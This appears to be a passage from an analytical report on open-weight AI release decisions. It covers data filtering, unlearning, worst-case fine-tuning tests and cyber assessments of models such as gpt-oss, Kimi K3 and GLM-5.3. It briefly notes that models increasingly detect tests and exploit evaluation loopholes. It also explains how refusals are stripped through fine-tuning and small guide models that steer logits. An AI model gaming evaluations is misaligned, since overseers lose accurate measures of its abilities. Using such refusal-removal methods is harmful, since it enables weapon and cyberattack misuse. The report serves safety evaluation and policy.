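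1. Software searched every document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model had drawn up from 24,453 scientific documents on sensitive biology. About 92% of documents contained too few of these terms to need a closer look, so they stayed in.
2. A small classifier read the other 8% and estimated how likely each document was to be sensitive. The software removed those that scored above a threshold. The researchers had trained the classifier on 198,184 documents, including biology texts that experts had labelled.

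Searching for words takes little computation, and the classifier had to read only about one document in twelve. It used an estimated 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little. Their "strong" filter skipped the classifier and removed every document that the blocklist had flagged. This took out 8.42% of the main training text and 9.36% of the text for a short final phase, which contained more high-quality and specialist material. The "weak" filter differed only in that final phase, where it used the classifier to keep many harmless documents that the blocklist had flagged, cutting the share removed to 4.96%.

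O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models had learned with the same kind of multiple-choice biology questions that Tamirisa and colleagues used to test TAR. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%, so they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version that never shows the model the options together and instead compares the probability the model assigns to each one. On this version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on 53 subjects outside biology, on common sense and on reading comprehension showed no clear loss.

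The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of sensitive biology text, more than ten times as much as the best earlier safeguards had withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore any of the missing knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, since anyone able to run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They expect good training data to be the bigger obstacle. The research dataset and its questions cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble. No one knows how much of it an attacker would need.

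Their models were also weak. They had no instruction tuning, and their training stopped once the unfiltered model could answer half of the standard biology questions. A large reasoning model might need fewer examples to learn a subject, or work out more of it on its own.

### The gpt-oss result

OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss too. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the company reused its filters from the earlier GPT-4o and cut several biology-related datasets by about half. They compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way. They trained both models to stop refusing and gave them the same biology tests. If the cut had worked, gpt-oss should have fallen behind, but it scored about as well as its general ability would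 predict. The researchers concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

This is weaker evidence against filtering than it may seem. Halving a dataset is different from removing a subject. If 200 documents explain a technique and the developer discards 100 at random, a large model can still learn the technique from the rest. The comparison also used two different models rather than one model trained with and without the cut, so other differences could have hidden an effect.

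Kyle O'Brien, the lead researcher on *Deep Ignorance*, writes in a series of online posts, *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, that he finds OpenAI's result hard to reconcile with the positive ones, and he asks for more transparent research. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that developers often don't publish how much data they removed, so outsiders can't easily settle the matter.

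Anthropic's results fall in between. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data, then trained models from scratch. Filtering cut the models' lead over random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% and preserved useful abilities. On a test where guessing gives 25%, for example, a model that had scored 40% would drop to 35%.

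Removing individual tokens from training data may be more precise than removing whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried this with medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. With filtering, a model with 1.8 billion weights would need about 7,000 times as much computation to learn medicine equally well. The effect was larger in bigger models.

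All these filters depend on correctly labelled data. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) warn in *Beyond Data Filtering* that labelling is expensive at this scale. They add that larger models learn more from each example, so such models could learn a dangerous capability from even a few mislabelled documents.

### Why subjects are easier to remove than tendencies

Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering gives more durable protection when it removes a whole field of science or engineering. It has worked less well for narrow scientific topics and for simple tendencies such as writing toxic text or complying with harmful requests.

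O'Brien and colleagues checked the result about tendencies on models that Maini and colleagues had trained on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful content. These models were not consistently harder to fine-tune into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones, and a prompt with enough bad examples could still make them behave badly. Earlier work had found that, after safety training, models trained on filtered data sometimes resisted harmful prompts less well than models trained on unfiltered data.

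O'Brien and colleagues propose that a model doesn't need precise information to be rude or to agree to a request. It can pick up these tendencies from almost any text, or from a few examples in a prompt. A laboratory technique, by contrast, is precise, and only a small share of documents explain it. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the difference between willingness and ability. It also means that filtering can't replace refusal training, because a model that knows nothing about pathogens may still write a threatening letter.

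Narrow topics are harder to filter out, perhaps because a model can fill a small gap from related material. Someone replying to O'Brien's post argues that a truly intelligent model with a good grasp of chemistry and biology would work out the dangerous parts for itself. If so, filtering would become less effective as models improve.

The scaling results give mixed evidence on this. Larger filtered models fall further behind unfiltered models of the same size on the missing subject, as Rathi and Radford found for medicine. But *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports similar experiments in which larger models were still better at the missing subject than smaller ones in absolute terms. The absolute level is what matters for deciding whether a model is dangerous. All of these experiments used models much smaller than the leading open-weight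 ones.

### Skills that help both attackers and defenders

Cybersecurity is a harder case than biology. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same understanding of code whether the aim is to repair it or exploit it. A filter that removed everything an attacker could use would probably leave a model that programs poorly and is of little help to people defending their own systems. Casper and colleagues list this as an open problem.

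One possible answer is to train on the sensitive text but store what the model learns from it separately. Roland and colleagues, at the research company AE Studio and Anthropic, add small groups of extra neurons, called modules, to every layer of a model, with one module for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology text, it uses both its general weights and the virology module to predict the next token, but most of the resulting changes are made to the module. Virology knowledge therefore collects in the module, and deleting the module removes most of that knowledge.

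The researchers tested this on a model with 800 million weights. The training data included 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Deleting a subject's module worked nearly as well as never training on that subject, and the resulting model resisted malicious fine-tuning about as well as one trained on filtered data. In another test, the researchers removed the labels from half of the data. The modules then isolated sensitive knowledge better than filtering, which treated all the unlabelled text as harmless.

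A developer could use this method to publish a model without its sensitive modules and offer the complete model to vetted customers through a hosted service. The developer would have to remove the modules from the published file, since anyone who downloaded them could switch them on.

The cybersecurity result should be read with caution because the researchers measured only how well the model predicted text. They scored this as the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to predict the text equally well, so 0.5 matches the ordinary model halfway through training. A model could predict security articles badly and still be good at finding flaws in programs. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* acknowledges that no one has tried the method on real tasks or at the scale of a leading model, and that some skills may be too entangled with general knowledge for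 any method to separate.

In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), Thinking Machines, the company behind the open-weight Inkling models, says it is also researching whether developers can separate dangerous capabilities from general intelligence, either by selecting pretraining data or by intervening afterwards. It calls this "an active research question rather than an established solution".

A month later, in *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), Thinking Machines offered researchers up to $50,000 in computing credits for work on questions like this one. One proposal is to train a model on skills that should favour defenders, such as detecting attacks and hardening systems, and then measure how much both defence and offence improve. The company hypothesises that some skills favour one side. It warns that an apparent gap between the two could come from suppressing the offensive skills,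 and might then disappear once someone attacked the model.

### Why unlearned knowledge often returns

Filtering requires a developer to plan ahead, since changing the filter means retraining the model. Unlearning takes much less compute. It trains a finished model further to remove a particular capability.

But the capability often comes back. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that a few dozen training examples can undo current methods of this kind in minutes. Roland and colleagues found the same weakness in an unlearning method called MaxEnt. After malicious fine-tuning, their unlearned model was nearly as good at the sensitive subjects as a model that had never unlearned them.

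A likely reason is that unlearning mostly changes how a model uses what it knows. O'Brien and colleagues cite research by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" around existing capabilities. The model behaves as if the capability were gone, but the weights that produce it are largely intact. Further training therefore only has to remove the wrapper, whereas a model trained on filtered data has to learn the subject from the beginning.

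O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a model so that sensitive text no longer produces the internal activations it used to. The two methods had almost opposite strengths:

| Test | Filtering | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt | Some protection | Better protection |
| Fine-tuning on sensitive text | Much better protection | Weak |
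| Fine-tuning on unrelated text | Unaffected | Soon fails |
| A document that contains the answer | No protection | Good protection |
| Such a document plus fine-tuning | Fails | Fails |
| A guide model during decoding | Not tested | Not tested |

Combining them protected better against worked examples and against changes to the model's internal states, but it didn't solve the problem in the fifth row.

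The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology. They had a language model rewrite the sensitive documents with errors and added the results to the final phase of training. This did not convincingly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that even inaccurate text about biology made the models better at guessing the answers.

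### What documents, further training or a guide could restore

Supplying the missing information is the simplest way around a filter. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about scientific papers and asked each one with and without the paper's abstract. Filtered models did well with the abstract. They could still read and reason about biology even though they hadn't memorised the answers.

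O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this adds little danger, because a person who can search for a document can also read it. This argument is convincing for a single fact in a single abstract, but less so for a capable model that can search hundreds of technical papers, combine them and explain the result to a beginner.

Further training can restore knowledge too, and how easily seems to depend on the kind of model. Evo 2 is a biological model trained on genomes instead of ordinary text, and its developers left out some hazardous data. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that someone with no expertise in biology effectively undid this safeguard in a weekend with help from an AI coding agent. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that some dangerous knowledge can persist in such models despite filtering, so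 an attacker may not have to teach it again. These cases suggest that a filter offers little protection once an attacker has the missing data, though they don't contradict the language model results.

O'Brien and colleagues tested their filtered models with adversarial prompts, altered internal states, fine-tuning and retrieved documents. Roland and colleagues tested fine-tuning. Neither team used a small guide model to steer another model's token probabilities, so what follows is inference from the mathematics and from experiments on other subjects.

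A guide that has learned only to comply should restore almost nothing, as in the earlier example of the unfamiliar detective novel.

A guide with specialist knowledge is different. Suppose a question has four possible answers, and both the filtered model and the small untuned model give each one 25%. After specialist training, the small model gives the right answer 55% and the others 15% each. Proxy-tuning then gives the right answer and each wrong one these probabilities:

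$$0.25 \times \frac{0.55}{0.25} = 0.55 \qquad\qquad 0.25 \times \frac{0.15}{0.25} = 0.15$$

The guided model ends up with exactly the small model's probabilities, so the large model has added nothing.

On longer tasks, a guide could supply specialist facts while the large model supplied planning and general science, much as the large model does when it is given a retrieved document. The nearest measured example is the benign experiment with GPT-3.5, in which a much weaker guide supplied some knowledge of recent news, but the gain was small and the answers were single letters. An attacker would also first have to train a guide on the dangerous subject, which requires the same scarce data as fine-tuning the large model.

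Guidance may or may not work on unlearned models. If unlearning has taught a model a simple habit, such as changing the subject, a guide might reverse it as easily as a refusal. If it has scrambled the model's internal processing, the right answer may no longer stand out in the final scores, and a guide that hasn't learned the answer has no basis for choosing which token to raise. Fine-tuning can repair that processing because it changes the weights. Some unlearning methods might therefore resist guidance better than they resist fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues have published their models with and without each safeguard, so other researchers could test this.

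## Testing a model and deciding whether to release its weights

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer should test what the model can do once its refusals are gone. Further training, direct editing and guide models can all remove refusals, so a model's refusal rate is a poor measure of what people could do with a downloaded copy. The developer then has to compare the result with what other models already make possible, and weigh it against the benefits of release. Unlike the other ways of giving people access to a model, publishing its weights can't be reversed.

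### What a refusal benchmark misses

A refusal benchmark measures how often the released version of a model declines harmful requests, but people who download the weights can change that version. Wallace and colleagues consider this the main flaw in judging open-weight releases by their refusals. In one of their tests, which asks for long answers to questions about biological threats, the released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained away the model's refusals and improved its ability in biology, it scored above the expert benchmark of about 20%.

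A lack of refusals can also mislead. The same model never refused anything in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, so a benchmark that counted only refusals would have given it the worst possible score. But it couldn't complete any of the hardest tests without hints.

Suppose model A refuses 99% of harmful requests and could complete 60% of them if it didn't refuse, while model B refuses 10% and could complete 5%. On a well-guarded hosted service, A completes 0.6% of the requests and B completes 4.5%, so A is safer. Once someone has removed the refusals from downloaded copies, A completes 60% and B completes 5%. Refusal rates still matter for people who use a model without modifying it, but they can make the more dangerous of two open-weight models look safer.

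Refusals may also hide more dangerous capability in larger models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) tells developers to estimate how much more dangerous capability a model has without its safeguards than with them, and cites evidence that this gap widens with model size. The framework is the joint work of Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, and Z.ai, the name Zhipu AI uses outside China.

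Removing a model's refusals doesn't guarantee an accurate test result. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a test could miss a dangerous ability.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the larger of the two models as dangerous as a capable attacker could. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, specialised data and a computing budget of over a million dollars, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing, which cut refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero with little effect on its general abilities. They then trained it further in biology, with access to a web browser, and separately in cybersecurity.

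They compared the results with three open-weight models and with o3, then one of OpenAI's most capable hosted models. For the biology tests they used a version of o3 without refusals.

| Tests | Modified gpt-oss compared with o3 | Modified gpt-oss compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, OpenAI's own | One point better on one test, worse on the others | Level or slightly better on three tests, clearly better on one |
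| Biology, by the non-profit SecureBio | About the same on average | About 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser |
| Cybersecurity | No better on any test | Not compared |

The modified model still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. Cybersecurity training raised its score on professional-level hacking puzzles slightly, but within the margin of error. It failed mostly for general reasons, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up on promising approaches. The model would need an estimated 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching published code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but on a live system they would probably attract attention.

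The study informed OpenAI's release decision by addressing two questions in the gpt-oss model card. The first was whether attackers could fine-tune the model to reach OpenAI's "High" level of capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. In biology, High means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. The second was whether release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach High in either area. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as the released gpt-oss. OpenAI published the weights, and Wallace and colleagues write that their results contributed to that decision.

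This is much better evidence than a refusal rate, because it measures the model's ability after a serious attempt to increase it. But the training dataset was fairly small, the tools were simple, and OpenAI was assessing its own product. An attacker with better data or tools might have got more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did, so the study doesn't give a firm upper limit on the model's abilities. The researchers also gave the other open-weight models no extra training, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already get from those models and therefore overstated the risk that gpt-oss added.

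### Whether guidance needs its own test

A worst-case test already covers much of what a guide model could do. If the modified model complies with nearly every request, a guide that only promotes compliance can add almost nothing. Direct training also usually improves a skill more than guidance does, as the experiments on maths and reasoning showed. If a developer assumes that a model's refusals will fail, a full fine-tuning test is therefore the priority.

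A developer who claims that a model's refusals survive tampering needs to test them against guidance as well as fine-tuning, by using other models to adjust the large model's logits. Resistance to fine-tuning is little evidence of resistance to guidance.

Guidance may also make a model more capable. Wallace and colleagues didn't try combining gpt-oss with other language models, but they list it among the methods that might have raised its scores. Zhang and colleagues' experiments with small reasoning guides show that this is plausible. A developer could check by testing the model with the strongest available guides on a sample of tasks and comparing each combination with each model alone.

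Suppose the large model scores 60 on such a test with its refusals removed, the guide scores 45, the two together score 63, and the best model already available scores 62. Guidance raises the large model's score by 3 points, but the combination scores only 1 point higher than a model attackers can already use. If the combination scored 75, the developer would have found a risk that tests using only fine-tuning had missed.

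The developer of a small model also has to consider its use as a guide. A small model might score far below any danger level on its own and still improve a large model that is already public, especially now that Hayase and colleagues' byte-level method lets models with different vocabularies work together. Tests can't include guides that don't exist yet, and someone may publish a better one a month after release, so developers should leave some margin for better guides.

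### Marginal risk depends on the comparison

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. If a new model is no more useful to an attacker than one that anyone can download, its marginal risk is small even if it is dangerous. The estimate therefore depends on which existing models the developer compares the new one with.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23, four days before the deadline Moonshot had announced for releasing the weights. In one test, models had to turn known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. In another, they had to carry out a simulated 32-step attack on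 a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Measure | GLM-5.2, the leading open-weight model in June | Kimi K3 | Best hosted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on browser flaws | 24% | 32% | – |
| Flaws that gave full control of the target, out of 41 | – | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Network attacks completed, out of 10 | – | 1 | 6 and 7 |

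Kimi K3 was well behind the best hosted models but well ahead of any other model that people could download. Its developer could have called the marginal risk negligible compared with the hosted models, but not compared with the downloadable ones. The institutes had turned off the hosted American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

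These results are preliminary. With one success in ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to over 40%. The simulated network had no active defenders, and its designers had deliberately left a way in.

Hosted models are a fair baseline for marginal risk only to the extent that misusers can get harmful help from them. Wallace and colleagues used o3 without refusals as an upper limit on the help attackers could get from the hosted version by tricking it or by splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking parts. Fasano and colleagues found that the simple techniques that defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards did not work on Claude models with their safeguards on. If hosted safeguards are that much stronger, an open-weight model's marginal risk is better measured against other open-weight models than against hosted ones.

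Small marginal risks can add up. Suppose the best downloadable model scores 40 on a test, experts think 60 would be dangerous, and each new release beats the last by 3 points. Every developer can truthfully say that its model adds little, yet the seventh release scores 61. Wallace and colleagues cite this as a reason to consider absolute risk too, and Tse and colleagues recommend periodic reviews of the cumulative trend.

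How quickly open-weight models catch up with hosted ones affects how long defenders have to prepare. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July 2026 that leading open-weight models performed about as well as hosted ones released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. CAISI similarly found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, had cyber capabilities like those of Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jumps that hosted models made in April 2026.

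### From hosted access to public weights

A developer has options between keeping a model secret and letting the public download its weights. The main options differ in how much outsiders can do with the model and how much control the developer keeps.

| Option | What outsiders can do | What the developer can still do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Use the model through an API | Filter, monitor, patch and withdraw | Limits independent research and makes users dependent on the company |
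| Hosted fine-tuning | Train their own version on the company's computers | Monitor and revoke access | Customers may weaken the refusals |
| Weights for vetted groups | Study, change and run the model | Choose who receives it | A leaked copy can't be recalled |
| Public weights with some knowledge filtered out | Study, change and run the model | Publish newer versions | Others can supply the missing knowledge |
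| Public weights without filtering | Study, change and run the model | Publish newer versions | Anyone can use whatever the model knows |

The hosted options also prevent most token-by-token guidance, given how little the leading APIs now reveal.

Thinking Machines proposes using several of these options in sequence. Defenders would get early access to find and patch weaknesses. Vetted defenders could then fine-tune the model, and vetted researchers could study its internals. Monitored public access would let the developer see how people misuse the model while it could still respond. The company says the sequence need not end with public weights. It also sells hosted fine-tuning through a service called Tinker, which it argues gives users most of the benefits of openness at lower risk. Tse and colleagues point out that customers have used fine-tuning services to override hosted models' safeguards,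 so this option still needs close monitoring.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that on August 14 the company delayed the weights by two weeks because the model could find and exploit security flaws. Selected security partners got access first. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai also said it would offer the most sensitive cybersecurity functions only to verified users. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told them that, as far as Wagner knew, no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

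The delay gave defenders a short head start. Suppose early access reveals 100 serious flaws and maintainers fix five a day. After two weeks, 70 are fixed, and attackers who download the weights can look for the other 30. Many users would also still be running old versions of the software. The restriction to verified users was limited too, because a company can check identities on its own service but not on other people's computers. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* therefore describes Z.ai's guardrails as temporary, unlike the permanent registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their most capable cybersecurity models.

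### Base models and small siblings

Developers often release a family of models together, in several sizes and sometimes both before and after post-training. Such a family can include every model needed for proxy-tuning, and the models usually share a vocabulary. Zhou and colleagues' attack requires only a base model and its safety-trained version. Should a developer withhold some of these models?

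Withholding the small models in a family would achieve little. An attacker can take a small model from another family, remove its refusals or download a version without them, and use it as a guide. Many of the modified models on Hugging Face are small enough for this, and byte-level guidance makes it easier to use a guide with a different vocabulary. A guide from another family may match the large model less well than one from the same family. That could matter for difficult skills, but it should matter less for refusal, which is much easier to change.

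Researchers would lose more, because the Llama 2 tests of proxy-tuning and Qi and colleagues' work on shallow refusals both relied on published base and tuned versions of the same models. Smaller models from the same family also let people with modest hardware repeat experiments, and they can guide larger models toward safer responses.

The case for withholding a base model is stronger if the developer has found a way to make refusals last. Someone intent on misuse who can't remove the refusals from the tuned model could start from the base model, which never had them. At present, this matters little because refusals are so easy to remove from the tuned model.

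Filtering dangerous material out of the training data, unlike refusal training, affects the base model as well as its tuned version, so publishing the base model doesn't undermine the protection. But every model in the family should be trained with the same filter, because an unfiltered small model could answer dangerous questions directly or guide the large model by supplying the missing facts. The developer should therefore test the whole family together rather than approve each model separately.

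Licences don't solve the problem either. noze's *GLM-5.3* reports that Z.ai released a sibling model, Flash, under the permissive MIT licence and added a clause to the main model's licence that requires some very large companies to get permission. The clause may protect Z.ai's business, but it doesn't stop a small group from running the two models together.

### The dispute over GLM-5.3

Five months before its September 29 report on GLM-5.3, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattacks by itself, and gave access only to trusted defenders. Fasano and colleagues write that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. GLM-5.3 then made similar abilities available to anyone, with weak safeguards. The researchers concluded that the release had significantly increased what malicious actors could do, but acknowledged that it could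 also help defenders.

Other tests support the claim about capability. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), this was the firm's best result for an openly available model, though GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models. CAISI had also called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model in an assessment published on September 17.

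The best argument for restraint is that publishing weights too early can't be undone, whereas a developer who has waited too long can still publish them. Waiting is most valuable when defenders are using the time to fix flaws, as they were with Claude Mythos Preview. AISI sees the gap between hosted and open models as a chance for defenders to prepare, and each early release shortens it.

In August, Z.ai argued that an open world "must also have an open shield," according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The company published a record of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects alongside GLM-5.3. This shows that the model can help defenders, although finding a flaw is only the first step towards fixing it.

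Open weights can reach defenders that a restricted programme leaves out. A hospital or a small software project may not qualify as a trusted partner, and some organisations can't send their code to an outside company. Open-weight models can also be cheaper to run. AISI estimated that one long run on a simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with either of the Claude Opus models in the comparison. Attackers benefit from lower prices too, so the savings help whichever side was more constrained by cost.

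The 10,000 vulnerabilities found with Claude Mythos Preview are evidence that a restricted programme can also help defenders a great deal. They don't measure how many more a public release would have found, or how many attacks it would have caused. It's hard to tell which effect would be larger, because an attacker may need only one flaw while defenders have to fix flaws across a whole system, but defenders also have legal access to their own systems and can test them all day without hiding.

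*Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026) reports that Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest reason for open models. If a few companies control the best AI, they can decide who uses it, change it without their customers' agreement and raise its price. Thinking Machines adds that expertise in training and deploying models could become concentrated in a few labs, leaving everyone else less able to understand or govern the technology. These harms are harder to test for than a cyberattack, but not necessarily smaller.

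The concentration argument supports releasing open models in general more strongly than it supports releasing any particular dangerous one. A developer could publish a strong model for writing, science and medicine while withholding one with exceptional hacking skills. This compromise is harder if improving a model's general ability also improves its hacking skills, which may be the case.

The decision also depends on what one developer's restraint would achieve. An article in Lawfare argues that trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors cannot succeed, and that governments should concentrate on securing public and private systems. If a rival would publish an equally capable model three months later, withholding one gives defenders three more months to prepare. That delay has little benefit unless they use it well. But Lawfare's argument can also be self-fulfilling, because such a model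 will be released sooner if every developer acts on the assumption that someone will release one.

Companies on both sides of the debate over open weights have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, favours caution. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also warned in August about open models with cyber skills close to those of the leading models. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants the United States to develop more open models. These interests don't make their arguments wrong, but they make tests by public bodies such as AISI and CAISI more valuable.

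### How the 2026 frameworks would decide

Three documents from 2026 cover how to decide whether to release a model's weights. The International AI Safety Report reviews the evidence for governments, Concordia AI and Z.ai's framework offers developers a procedure, and Thinking Machines' policy explains how it decided to release its Inkling models.

| Document | Tests | Threshold for release | Main gap |
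|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues, February | Reviews existing methods | None | Makes no policy recommendations |
| Tse and colleagues, November | Simulated tampering, audits with full access to the weights, comparison with existing models | Green, yellow and red zones | No numerical cut-offs for open weights |
| Thinking Machines, July | Internal tests, four outside testers, a version without refusals | No material added risk compared with existing open-weight models | No fixed criteria for moving to the next stage |

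In their report, Bengio and colleagues write that governments that act too early may entrench ineffective measures, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The same dilemma applies to releasing weights. They also note that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because tests couldn't rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. An open-weight developer in the same position can't rely on those safeguards where they are filters and account checks. Tse and colleagues nevertheless cite the report's view that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk.

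Tse and colleagues' own framework is the most detailed of the three. They ask developers to consider where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do and how much harm society could withstand. A release crosses the threshold when the combined risk from the first three factors exceeds what society can withstand. A model that is unacceptable to release in 2026 could therefore be acceptable in 2027 if defences improve. The framework also sets a lower capability limit for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because a hosted model's other safeguards can reduce the risk.

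The result determines which zone a model falls into. In the green zone, the developer can release the model fully, but only if the risk stays broadly acceptable even for versions with the refusals removed. That condition is right because it doesn't rely on refusals, which won't last. In the yellow zone, the developer can make only a staged or restricted release, with extra safeguards. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. According to the framework, testing should also assume a skilled attacker even if most users are novices, because one professional team can strip the safeguards and publish the modified model for everyone else.

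The framework's weakest point is the yellow zone. A staged release controls who uses a model only until the last stage. If that stage is a public download, the model should meet the green standard by then. The framework cites GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release but doesn't give the model's zone or the evidence that justified releasing its weights. Z.ai made the model and helped write the framework, so an outside assessment would be more convincing.

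The framework also requires less testing for models that are well behind the best closed models. The problem is that such a model can still be a clear advance on what people can download, as Kimi K3 was. The amount of testing should also depend on how the model compares with the best open-weight model.

The framework's list of attacks for developers to consider includes fine-tuning, steering, model editing, merging and several other changes, but not guidance. Readers might take "steering" to include guidance, in which a second model adjusts the logits, but researchers usually use the word for changes to a model's internal activations. Naming guidance explicitly would help developers, especially those who claim that their models' refusals are tamper-resistant.

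Thinking Machines described its testing in more detail. Scale AI tested for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for dangerous weapons and cyber capabilities, and Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage. The company also trained versions of Inkling and Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests. These versions gave no help with weapons or cyberattacks beyond what existing open-weight models already gave, and the company released Inkling and Inkling-Small.

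That is the right kind of test, and including the smaller sibling was sensible. But the policy gives conclusions without scores, so readers can't judge how close the models came to causing concern. Thinking Machines acknowledges that it hasn't settled what evidence should justify each new stage, how uncertainty should affect the decision or what should stop a release, and it has promised a more detailed framework. Its comparison with existing open-weight models suits a developer behind the leaders but is less useful to one whose model would be more capable than any of those models.

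### What governments ask of developers

The frameworks are voluntary. Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that most efforts to manage AI risk were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to make some practices legal requirements.

The European Union's AI Act goes furthest among the rules that Tse and colleagues describe. Together with its code of practice, it expects developers of openly licensed general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to evaluate them, run adversarial tests, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Open-weight developers have difficulty reporting incidents because they can't see what happens on private computers. Tse and colleagues suggest monitoring modified versions on public sites and looking for similar misuse on hosted services, but admit that this would miss a lot.

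China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, recommends that developers and open-source communities agree on shared rules, specify prohibited uses and tell users about the risks and responsibilities of downloading a model. This could make responsibilities clearer, but users can ignore prohibited-use rules as easily as they can ignore licences.

In the United States, CAISI tests open-weight models and publishes its findings. Its assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 describe the models' capabilities and safeguards without approving or forbidding their release. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 8, about three weeks after the weights came out. It published its Kimi K3 assessment before the weights were due to be released, when the results could still have influenced the decision to release them.

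Under the EU code, people who modify a model after release also take on a provider's duties if their changes significantly affect its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. This wording fits a company that retrains a model and publishes the result. It applies less clearly to someone who runs a large model beside a small guide, because the combination can behave very differently than the large model alone even though neither model's weights have changed.
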